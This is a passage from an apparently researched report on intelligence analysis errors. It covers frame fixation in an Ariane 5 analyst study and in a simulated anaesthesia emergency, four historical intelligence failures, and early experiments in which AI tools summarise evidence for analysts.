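Analyst 9 had 18 years' experience but no background in rockets. He glanced through a November 1997 article about the second Ariane 5 launch and didn't comment on its passing mention that a software failure had sent the first one off course. He then read a newspaper report from the day after the first launch failed, when nobody yet knew the cause. It described exhaust nozzles that swivelled abnormally and broke off. "So it was mechanical," he concluded, and his briefing described a fault in the steering system. Everything in the newspaper report was true, but he had assumed the mechanical cause himself while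 fitting the evidence to a familiar kind of accident.

Patterson and colleagues suggest that he missed the mention of software because he was attending to the article's main subject. A compatible explanation, based on the data/frame model, is that he came across the contrary evidence before he had formed the idea it contradicted, so there was nothing for it to conflict with.

When the researchers asked how he would become more confident, he kept reading, found an article that explained the software fault, and changed his mind at once. He then opened the November 1997 article for the third time and took it as confirmation, before wondering whether it was "the same message". Analysts call this mistake "creeping validity". It is the same double counting as in the earlier example of the three AI summaries, but with a single document and no AI.

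Other statements repeated a document's error. The guidance units had shut down and supplied no guidance, but according to a translated report of July 1996, they had reset themselves in mid-flight and then steered from a false position. Analyst 6 reasoned aloud from this report and repeated its explanation in the briefing. The last article this analyst opened gave the correct account, but by then the analyst was trying to find out why tests had not revealed the fault, and gave no sign of noticing the conflict.

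Analyst 7 read the same two articles and one more. He read the translated report last and saw at once that it conflicted with what he had already read. He rejected it because the other account was more recent, had not been translated and came from a magazine that analysts trusted. He admitted that the false version "sounds good", and Patterson and colleagues think he would probably have believed it if he had read nothing else. The two analysts read the articles in a different order, which may explain the different outcomes, but analyst 7 also knew about the reused software before he started.

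The error arose when analyst 6 extracted facts from the report, and it went uncorrected because the analyst did not compare the conflicting accounts. Analyst 7 avoided it with the help of a date, a translation label and the name of a magazine. If an AI tool had merged the articles into one paragraph, he would have had none of these clues. Even a summary that listed its sources at the end might not have shown him which source supported which sentence.

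The hardest errors to catch came from information that had been correct when it was written. The day after the rocket failed with four scientific satellites aboard, newspapers quoted a project scientist who called the mission "dead, dead, dead". An article a month later also treated the satellites as lost for good. Analyst 6 read both and reported that the research had ended, but by April 1997 the project had approval to rebuild all four satellites. The analyst had followed a sound rule by finding two independent sources that agreed, but both predated the decision.

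Estimates of the delay to the next launch went wrong in a similar way. Analyst 6 put the delay at six months, as early reports had predicted, but it was well over a year. Analyst 4 looked for the original launch date and found an article giving it as May 1997. That date was itself a revision, because the plan before the failure had been to launch in about September 1996, but the analyst had no document showing this. The final briefing mentioned a delay without giving its length.

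Outdated statements arose mainly in searching and filtering, because the analysts had not opened the documents containing the corrections. In some cases they had opened the right document but were reading it for something else. Most inaccurate statements about the cause of the failure came from repeating a document's error, while most of those about its consequences came from missing an update. One error arose only at the last stage, when Analyst 3 told his audience that the software problem occurred after 44 seconds. That figure was in none of the articles he had read, and he had apparently misremembered it.

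After the study, Patterson, Woods and colleagues designed tools to find updates and show where reports conflict (*Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, 2001). A tool that finds corrections would help most with errors that ordinary cross-checking misses.

### What made the analysts confident

Most analysts stopped once they had an answer to each part of the question. When the researchers asked how confident they were, they talked about the quality of their sources and whether the reports agreed. None mentioned whether they had found the latest information. Analyst 6 made three of the six inaccurate statements and felt "very confident", because "everybody agrees". Analyst 9 rated his confidence three out of five and said he would want a second independent source. He also said he might stop at that point in his real job if he was busy or the request was unimportant.

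Analyst 8 protected himself in another way, by attributing the claims in his briefing with phrases like "it was reported that". This may be why the coders found nothing inaccurate in the briefing, since it can be true that someone reported a claim even if the claim is false. Attribution also gives the client a way to question the claim. AI-drafted text can lose this protection if it states attributed claims as facts.

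The analysts Patterson and colleagues studied mostly compared reporters' finished accounts with one another and judged their sources. The researchers saw little of the process described in theory, in which analysts collect evidence, list possible explanations and choose the one that explains the evidence best. The reporters had already chosen an explanation and arranged the facts around it, so an analyst could pass on an implausible explanation without ever testing it. This weakens the view of Sieck's group that a tool for condensing data cannot transmit a frame, since analyst 6 received one from a few sentences in the translated report.

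The study has clear limits. It covers one case, in a field that most of the participants did not know, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The case also had a definite answer that an official body had published and that was in the database, which is true of few intelligence questions.

### Early stopping and fixation

Fixation means keeping a frame after the available evidence should have led one to revise it. De Keyser and Woods described it in 1990 as a failure to revise one's assessment of a changing and risky situation. The term is a poor description of Analyst 9's mistake, because he gave up his wrong explanation as soon as he read an article that contradicted it.

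Woods later distinguished four ways such reasoning fails, which Patterson and colleagues list in their report. The first is fixation, which can happen because the original assessment was wrong or because the situation has since changed. The second is misdirecting attention, by chasing too many irrelevant changes or dismissing too many relevant ones. The third is failing to think of plausible alternatives. The fourth is preferring the simplest explanation without considering how likely it is or what would follow from acting on it. Analysts could make this last error with the Ariane evidence by attributing everything to the software fault, which did not explain an unexpected roll during the ascent. The roll had a separate, mechanical cause.

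Most of the analysts' errors fit poor attention better than fixation, because the analysts had not opened a document or had not registered a sentence in it. In the examples that Patterson and colleagues describe in detail, nobody recognised contrary evidence and then explained it away. AI tools would need to address the two problems differently. Showing the missing document to someone who stopped early may be enough, as it was for analyst 9, but someone who is fixated has already seen the contrary evidence and found a reason to set it aside.

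### Fixation in a simulated operating theatre

Medicine offers better material on people who had the evidence in front of them and still did not change their minds. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, analyse an experiment in which Jenny Rudolph watched 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees deal with a simulated emergency. Each trainee took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen began to fall. The trainee could suspect an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but there was evidence against each of these. The real cause was mucus that partly blocked the breathing tube. Some air still got through, though not enough to keep her alive, and treating any other condition brought no lasting improvement.

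Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups according to what they said and did.

| Pattern | Trainees | Solved the problem | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 (5%) | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 (28%) | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Wandering | 17 (44%) | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
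| Adaptive | 9 (23%) | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The last three columns are averages. The stalled trainees could not form a diagnosis that was plausible enough to act on. The fixated ones formed one quickly and kept coming back to it. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007), an earlier version of the analysis, adds that most fixated trainees kept repeating a single treatment and came to interpret the results as support for their diagnosis.

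The fixated trainees considered almost four diagnoses on average but gave most of them only a brief look. The wandering trainees considered the most diagnoses, but none of these trainees solved the problem. They moved from one idea to the next before carrying out enough steps to rule anything out. The adaptive trainees considered slightly fewer diagnoses than the wanderers but tested them much more thoroughly.

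Some of these differences follow from the method, because Rudolph grouped the trainees by their behaviour. The number who solved the problem is more informative, though it comes from one scenario and trainees with an intermediate level of knowledge. The percentages describe how these trainees handled a blocked tube and are not general rates of fixation.

### When early commitment helps

More trainees failed by wandering than by fixating, although the usual advice against fixation is to consider more possibilities. To explore why, Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of a doctor who carries out the steps that belong to the leading diagnosis, interprets the results, and develops an alternative, all at the same time. The more plausible the leading diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new results. When the alternative becomes more plausible, it replaces the leading diagnosis,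 and the doctor starts again with a new set of steps.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that testing an explanation takes six minutes, but a new idea begins to look more attractive after four. A doctor with no attachment to any explanation switches every four minutes and never sees a result, even when the explanation is correct. A doctor with a moderate attachment waits for each result, drops three wrong explanations in 18 minutes and then confirms the right one. A doctor whose attachment is strong enough to discount the results never abandons the first explanation.

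The model behaves in much the same way. In the main runs, the fourth diagnosis was correct. A simulated doctor with a strong bias towards the current diagnosis never moved past the first, while one with a weak bias reached the fourth but abandoned it before the supporting evidence had built up. Only a moderate bias led to the correct diagnosis. The published version of the paper, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), therefore treats confirmation bias as potentially helpful.

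Speed can make up for weak commitment. Morrison and colleagues varied the time the wandering doctor needed for the steps from 1 to 16 minutes. When the steps were quick enough, the doctor kept the correct diagnosis with no increase in bias. The danger was greatest when new alternatives appeared very fast, and a stronger attachment to the current diagnosis then did little to help.

This argument rests on a model that the researchers fitted to the same 39 trainees, so it shows only that moderate commitment could have produced the successes. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. Fixation, for instance, might come from generating alternatives slowly. The researchers did not ask some trainees to commit early and others to wait. Kevin Dunbar's gene experiment is consistent with the argument, since participants who tried to explain contrary results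 tended to succeed.

In the rocket study, commitment to a hypothesis helped one analyst. Analyst 7 already believed that the cause lay in the guidance software, so he searched only for "software" and "guidance". His list had only 66 documents but included seven of the nine best, a higher share than anyone else achieved, and he opened five of them. His belief led him past the early reports, which were written before the cause was known. Analyst 8 started with the idea that the engines were to blame, but he used neutral search terms. If he had searched for "propulsion", he might have collected a convincing file of early speculation. A search based on a hypothesis is efficient when the hypothesis is right, but that efficiency works against the analyst when an AI tool has supplied a wrong one.

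### From the operating theatre to the analyst's desk

The rocket study gives only limited support to the idea that analysts should find it easier to reconsider than anaesthetists because they usually have more time. Extra time helps little if an analyst sees no need to use it. The participants had hours available but finished in 24 to 96 minutes, and those who took longer did better. Analyst 9 had considered the job done, but corrected himself when the researchers gave him a reason to continue.

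Feedback is a bigger difference. The trainees had a monitor that showed the patient's oxygen level falling, so they knew something was still wrong even if they misread the cause, but eleven of them still fixated. No instrument alerts an analyst to a mistaken briefing. Patterson and colleagues point to further obstacles. A sensor in an engine or an operating theatre measures the same thing in the same place each time, and engineers can often set an alarm for abnormal values. Analysts depend on reports by people who chose what to observe and how to describe it. Experts may disagree about what would count as abnormal, and the people under observation may be trying to deceive. Fixation, once established, therefore probably lasts longer in analysis than in the operating theatre. The trainee study does not show how often analysts fixate.

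Working habits may add to the problem. Rob Johnston interviewed hundreds of people in and around US intelligence and found no standard method of analysis, according to Gregory Treverton's foreword to *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005). The most common practice was a limited round of brainstorming based on previous analysis, which favoured confirming earlier views. Analysts who work this way take their first frame from colleagues, and may then see agreement with those colleagues' old reports as independent support.

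The case for early commitment is weaker in analysis. Morrison and colleagues state that their theory applies where people must act to learn anything. A doctor has to begin a treatment to find out whether it works, but an analyst can read about three explanations without committing to any of them. In their model, results also support a correct diagnosis and count against a wrong one, but intelligence is rarely so clear. For example, a loyal general would be expected to swear loyalty in public, and so would a general planning a coup.

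The value of a definite test carries over. Major A. S., for example, checked his idea about student pilots on a map. A frame helps in this way when the analyst can use it to work out what to look for next, including evidence that would prove the frame wrong.

An AI tool that proposes explanations can produce ten rival hypotheses in seconds, but checking any one of them may still take days or require new collection. In Morrison and colleagues' model, generating alternatives quickly and testing them slowly produces wandering. If the model applies to analysts at all, they should want each hypothesis to come with a test they have time to carry out. Without such tests, a long list of hypotheses could leave them no better off than a single wrong one.

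## What past intelligence failures show about unrevised frames

The participants in the rocket and operating-theatre studies worked for a few hours at most, with nothing real at stake. Official inquiries into intelligence failures cover weeks or years of real work, and the investigators could read secret files and question witnesses. In two well-documented cases, Israel's surprise in the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the US estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, analysts kept their frames against the evidence. In two others, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, people relied on data from technical systems. AI played no part in any of these cases, so all comparisons with AI tools are analogies.

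### Yom Kippur, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973. Israel's leaders began to expect a full-scale war only early that morning, and they thought it would start at 18:00. The army had to call up its reserves in haste. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, put most of the blame on Military Intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to a frame known as "the conception". According to this frame, Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would attack only together with Egypt.

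Analysts had plenty of evidence against their frame. They received numerous warnings in the days before the war and knew that the forces along both fronts were larger than ever. A lieutenant in Southern Command gave documents on Egypt's war preparations to his superior on 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Ashraf Marwan, a source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned on 1 October that war was coming, and again the night before it began.

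The analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. This knowledge shield was persuasive because it had been right before, when Egypt held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, testified that an officer who sees troops massing for the fourth time takes it "as data of a drill". His reasoning has some force, because troops mass before exercises as well as attacks. But the unprecedented size of the forces, and the way they faced the front lines, could have distinguished the two.

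The frame also limited the search for evidence. Zeira had additional means of collecting intelligence that might have revealed important information, but he did not use them. An analyst who is sure that nothing will happen has little reason to look harder, and the resulting lack of evidence then seems to support the frame.

Few people were in a position to object. The Intelligence Branch was the only body that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the cabinet all received the same assessment. Zeira had also promised enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. Junior officers who disagreed took a risk, and one was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, according to Keinon in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. Zeira's head of research, Arye Shalev, told the Commission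 that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but his assessments had never departed from it.

Analysts started with a frame, and the main failures came when they fitted evidence to it without comparing it with other frames. An AI background note could have a similar effect if it described a troop movement as "a regular exercise" and left out its size.

Egyptian secrecy is a rival explanation for Israel's surprise. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know about the attack two days before it happened. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, draws on a distinction between technical surprise, in which the enemy hides something that observers would have thought possible, and behavioural surprise, in which the enemy does something that observers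 did not expect of it. Secrecy helps explain why Israel lacked firm proof of Egypt's intentions, but it doesn't explain why analysts misread forces they could see.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, had probably stockpiled chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that all of this was wrong. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* (2005) describes how analysts handled the main pieces of evidence.

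The analysts started from what they had learned in 1991, that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had thought. The Commission thought it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons again, but found that this suspicion had "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed, reliable source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

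Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". The US Army's rocket specialists could have corrected the mistake, but they judged the tubes' specifications too precise for rockets without knowing those of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it was based on, or comparable US rockets. The CIA's analysts accepted this judgment because it came from the experts.

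Most of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who made it up. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to him, and the US military service that distributed his reports never vetted him. Warnings began in May 2000, when an American official who met him noticed he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In 2001 satellite images showed a wall blocking the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts suggested the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service said parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

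That autumn, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. But Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile facilities, while two other sources had supplied one each. The weapons analysts knew how much depended on him, but they trusted him because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible. At a heated meeting in December, one of these analysts prevailed over a sceptical operations officer, and a summary circulated the next day played down the officer's doubts.

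The estimate's wording made the problem worse. It attributed the claim about mobile facilities to several sources and called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a general reader would have understood it to mean that he was reliable. The estimate also used a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator, because the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling false reports.

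#### How uncertainty disappears in layers

The WMD Commission also criticised "layering", in which analysts base a judgment on an earlier one without carrying forward the earlier one's uncertainty. The Senate Intelligence Committee had made the same criticism in 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

The estimate's claim that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile within the past year rested largely on satellite images of vehicles moving what analysts took to be chemical weapons at ammunition depots. After the war, imagery analysts decided that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Some of the apparent increase in activity may also have come from taking more pictures. The United States had more than doubled its imagery collection on suspected weapons sites, but the analysts did not know how much coverage of the depots had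 grown.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 70% sure the vehicles are carrying chemical weapons and, if they are, 80% sure that the stockpile is growing. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A later writer who treats the cargo as a fact will report an 80% chance that the stockpile is growing. If a third judgment is 80% likely when the first two are correct, the chance that all three are true is about 45%, but its author may again write 80%. This error differs from counting one source several times because the writer leaves out doubts instead of adding false support.

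Layering also linked judgments about different types of weapon. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed that drift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. His fabrications thus made them more confident that Iraq had a chemical programme, a subject on which he had not reported. An AI-written background paper based on earlier AI summaries could similarly add such layers within minutes.

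Some doubts remained in the estimate, which included dissents from the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force. But some people read the key judgments at the front without reading the rest. John McLaughlin of the CIA later said that the full text explained the uncertainties much better than those judgments did, according to PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*.

#### Collection and political pressure

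Poor collection also contributed. The Los Angeles Times reports that after 1998 the CIA had no human source of its own inside Iraq reporting on the country's weapons programmes. Better analysis could have shown how little evidence there was, but not what Saddam Hussein had done with the weapons.

The role of political pressure in the Iraq estimates is still in dispute. The WMD Commission found no evidence of it, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing their judgments. But the Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden change from earlier assessments suggests undue influence but does not prove it. Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on policy pressure and a collapse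 in relations between policymakers and the agencies. Other countries' services also believed Iraq had WMD, so pressure in Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

Even after the invasion, analysts could lose their posts for questioning the frame. The CIA removed two analysts for "causing waves" when they doubted Curveball, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). At least one of them had raised the doubts while working in Iraq in 2003. The removals came too late to explain the 2002 estimate, but they may help explain why the agency was slow to correct it.

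### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the aircraft flew for only seven minutes. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and sent only a civilian identification code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several said it was descending.

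The mistaken identification probably began with an extraction error, in which an operator attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. He selected the airliner on his console as it left an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. His code reader did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the airport, probably including one from a military plane on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display. Aegis itself never linked the military code to the airliner.

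When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats repeated this without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. Everyone could see the aircraft's position and the F-14 label on the large display, but it could not show altitude. The altitude readings that contradicted the frame appeared only on individual consoles.

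Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* suggests instead that the captain received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. In its account, he identified the aircraft he meant by its original track number, 4474, which the system had since given to a US Navy jet that really was descending. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, but his timeline shows that one operator briefly called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the 450 knots in the later account.

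At least one officer on the *Vincennes* suggested the right alternative. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Crew members on a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, read the civilian code and took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight. Their captain also concluded that it was an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, but did not report this because he assumed that Aegis, which he could not see, gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. The officer on the *Vincennes*, by contrast, could have checked a correct system at a glance but trusted his colleagues instead.

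Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, said the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one item would have changed the decision when the captain had so little time.

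The false account persisted after the attack. The ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The aircraft actually passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe's initial public statement also described the aircraft as diving. An analyst working from those first reports would have found them consistent.

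### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a military supply agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the agency's account to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The CIA had the right street address for the headquarters but needed map coordinates, and none of the three maps it consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the location with techniques that soldiers use to find distant objects on land but that are too imprecise for bombing. The error occurred in extraction, when the officer turned the address into coordinates. The CIA held three meetings on the target, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. The target file then went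 to military reviewers without any warning about the method, and they assumed the coordinates were accurate.

The next safeguard was a search of several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target. All of them still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. The search found nothing, so the reviewers thought the area was clear. The databases were designed to list targets, and few people had reason to keep embassy addresses current. The reviewers also compared the target's coordinates with data that a government mapping analyst had entered, a check that Tenet called circular. Comparing an AI summary with itself would be similarly circular.

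US officials had visited the new embassy, and some CIA staff knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. A 1997 intelligence report on another subject gave the correct address, but nobody added it to the databases. The principal map from 1997 showed an unidentified building at the target site, according to USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that Tenet had warned about the state of the databases two months before the bombing.

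One intelligence officer did question the location. He heard about the target by chance and remembered that the supply agency was a block away. He phoned a targeting officer in Naples three days before the attack. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for a training course without passing it on. He called again on the day of the attack, when the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Europe thought he was saying that the building was a different but still legitimate target, and neither they nor he suspected that it was an embassy.

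Tenet was defending his own agency, and The New York Times reported that many Chinese officials did not believe the bombing was an accident. But he still made damaging admissions in his testimony, especially about the three meetings and the circular check.

### What happened to the doubts

Somebody had relevant doubts in every case.

| Case | Main stages where errors arose | Evidence that could have exposed the error | Who had doubts |
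|---|---|---|---|
| Yom Kippur | First frame; fitting evidence | Size and direction of the deployments | Junior officers; a Mossad source |
| Iraq's weapons | Extracting; fitting evidence; writing up | Specifications of the Iraqi rocket; image of the wall | Operations officers; foreign services; dissenting agencies |
| Iran Air 655 | Extracting; fitting evidence | Altitude on the consoles | An officer on board; the crew of the *Sides* |
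| Belgrade embassy | Extracting; handing on | Staff knowledge; the 1997 report | One intelligence officer |

People questioned some of the errors in these cases, but their doubts did not reach or persuade those who made the judgment. In Belgrade, nobody questioned the method used to find the location until it was nearly too late. The result looked like any other set of coordinates, so the reviewers had no sign that it was an estimate. The words "exercise", "credible" and "F-14" had a similar effect because they conveyed a conclusion without the evidence for it, as a one-line AI summary could.

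Doubts about a piece of evidence are also more useful to someone who knows how much depends on it. The CIA division chief had reason to distrust Curveball but did not know that the estimate relied on this source. If this had been stated plainly in the estimate, he might have pressed harder.

### Hindsight and selection

Such doubts look more obvious in an inquiry than they did at the time. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick the lieutenant's documents or the image of the wall out of thousands of items. The analysts had to judge them among many other reports, some of them false. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" and did not fault analysts for first suspecting that Iraq had weapons. The Belgrade officer's memory also looks more decisive now that we know he was right.

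These cases are also a biased sample, because governments investigate disasters but rarely the occasions when analysts dismissed a warning and nothing happened. Suppose analysts explain away 100 warnings and are right about 95 of them. Investigators who studied only the other five would find a knowledge shield every time and might conclude that knowledge shields cause failure, although the analysts used them just as often when they were right. In May 1973, for example, the exercise explanation was correct. The cases can show how an error survived, but not how often such errors survive or which stage of the work is the most dangerous.

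Lessons from one failure can also contribute to the next. Analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and their determination not to repeat the mistake made them too ready to see hidden weapons in 2002.

### How far such failures can be prevented

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that many causes of intelligence failure are dilemmas that nobody can fully resolve. Leaders don't have time for some of the usual remedies, and other remedies create new problems. For instance, if Israel had called up its reserves whenever Egyptian troops massed, it would also have called them up for Egyptian exercises. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws two propositions from Betts's work: accurate signals are always present before a major failure, and failures are nevertheless inevitable. The four cases fit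 the first proposition but can't test the second, because all of them are failures.

Betts also blamed leaders more than analysts, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The Agranat Commission and the WMD Commission mostly blamed intelligence officials. Their remits may partly explain the difference. The Agranat Commission considered ministers' direct responsibility only, and The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune criticises it for neglecting diplomacy and strategy. The WMD Commission could not examine how policymakers used the estimate.

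In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis studied the Iraq estimate and the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, he argued that revolutions are very hard to predict because neither the rebels nor the rulers know how events will turn out, and that stolen secrets seldom help. By contrast, someone could in principle have uncovered the truth about Iraq's weapons, but Jervis thought that better analysis of the available evidence would mainly have made the estimate less certain, without reversing its conclusion.

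The WMD Commission was somewhat more optimistic. It wanted groups that were free to argue against the prevailing view, but warned that these would not be enough if they only reviewed finished judgments. It said analysts also needed to weigh each piece of evidence against alternative explanations, as structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses require. Yet it doubted that even a closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the estimate's conclusions. It thought analysts could have been "less wrong" and could have told policymakers how little evidence they had.

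## Experiments in which AI supplies the evidence

An experiment, unlike an inquiry, can measure how often people accept false items, provided the researchers know which items are false. Several teams have run experiments in which an AI tool searches, filters, summarises or answers a factual question, and a person forms the judgment. The results mainly concern two of the six work stages: searching and filtering, and extracting and summarising.

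### Fifty articles in half an hour

The experiment closest to real intelligence work took place at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence half an hour to answer a military leader's questions about the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria.

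Sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, on 4 April 2017. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a store or factory where insurgents kept the gas. The United States responded by firing cruise missiles at the Al Shayrat airfield.

The soldiers worked from 50 press articles, some from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites. About a third of the articles were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack only in passing, for instance in stock market news, and the rest had nothing to do with it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not separate the useful ones from the rest.

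The researchers randomly gave half of the soldiers an AI tool called deepCOM. Its search function answered typed questions and cited the articles it used. The tool also summarised each paragraph in one sentence and tagged the times, places, organisations and people in every article. The other soldiers had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no tags. After the researchers excluded one participant for technical reasons, 14 soldiers with AI and 15 without remained.

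The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering questions in a few key points, naming at least one source for each answer. In the last five minutes they rated how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without the AI functions or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The analysts' answers served as the standard for scoring.

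| Type of question | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers (tasks 1 and 3) | 7.1 | 4.6 | Significant |
| Longer, mostly factual answers (task 4, first part of task 6) | 5.4 | 2.8 | Borderline |
| Argumentative answers (tasks 2 and 5, second part of task 6) | 5.7 | 4.1 | Not significant |
| Total | 18.2 | 11.5 | Significant |

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with questions that have a direct factual answer, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the total gain, because the researchers grouped the tasks by whether the gap was significant and then looked for what the questions in each group had in common. Even on the argumentative questions, the AI group scored about 40% higher. With so few participants, that gap could be luck or a real benefit. Two of the three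 argumentative tasks also came late, when both groups were running out of time.

The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts', with an average deviation of 0.85, compared with 1.04 for the other group. But the two groups did not differ in confidence, and both were less confident than the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the soldiers knew they had not had time to look at everything. If so, time pressure left them with a general sense that they might be missing something, and the AI tool did not remove it.

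The scoring measures agreement with seven expert colleagues, a reasonable standard for a casualty figure but a weaker one for a disputed attack. A soldier who found something the experts had missed got no credit, and Nitzl and colleagues accept that the AI group may have beaten the experts on some questions without this appearing in the scores. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the team declared no conflict of interest.

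*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* also found that the benefit varied with the task. In that 2025 field experiment, people with generative AI scored 17% higher on a document comprehension task and finished 34% faster than people without it. On a data task, they scored 12% lower and were not significantly faster.

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, also ran a preliminary study of "uplift", meaning how much AI improves performance in intelligence work. They expect AI models to combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media records and documents into one system that analysts can question. The study was meant to evaluate the systems' capabilities, but even a very capable system can make errors that its users fail to notice.

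### The errors nobody planted

Nitzl and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their experiment cannot show how often soldiers would have caught them. However, the tool made some informative mistakes of its own.

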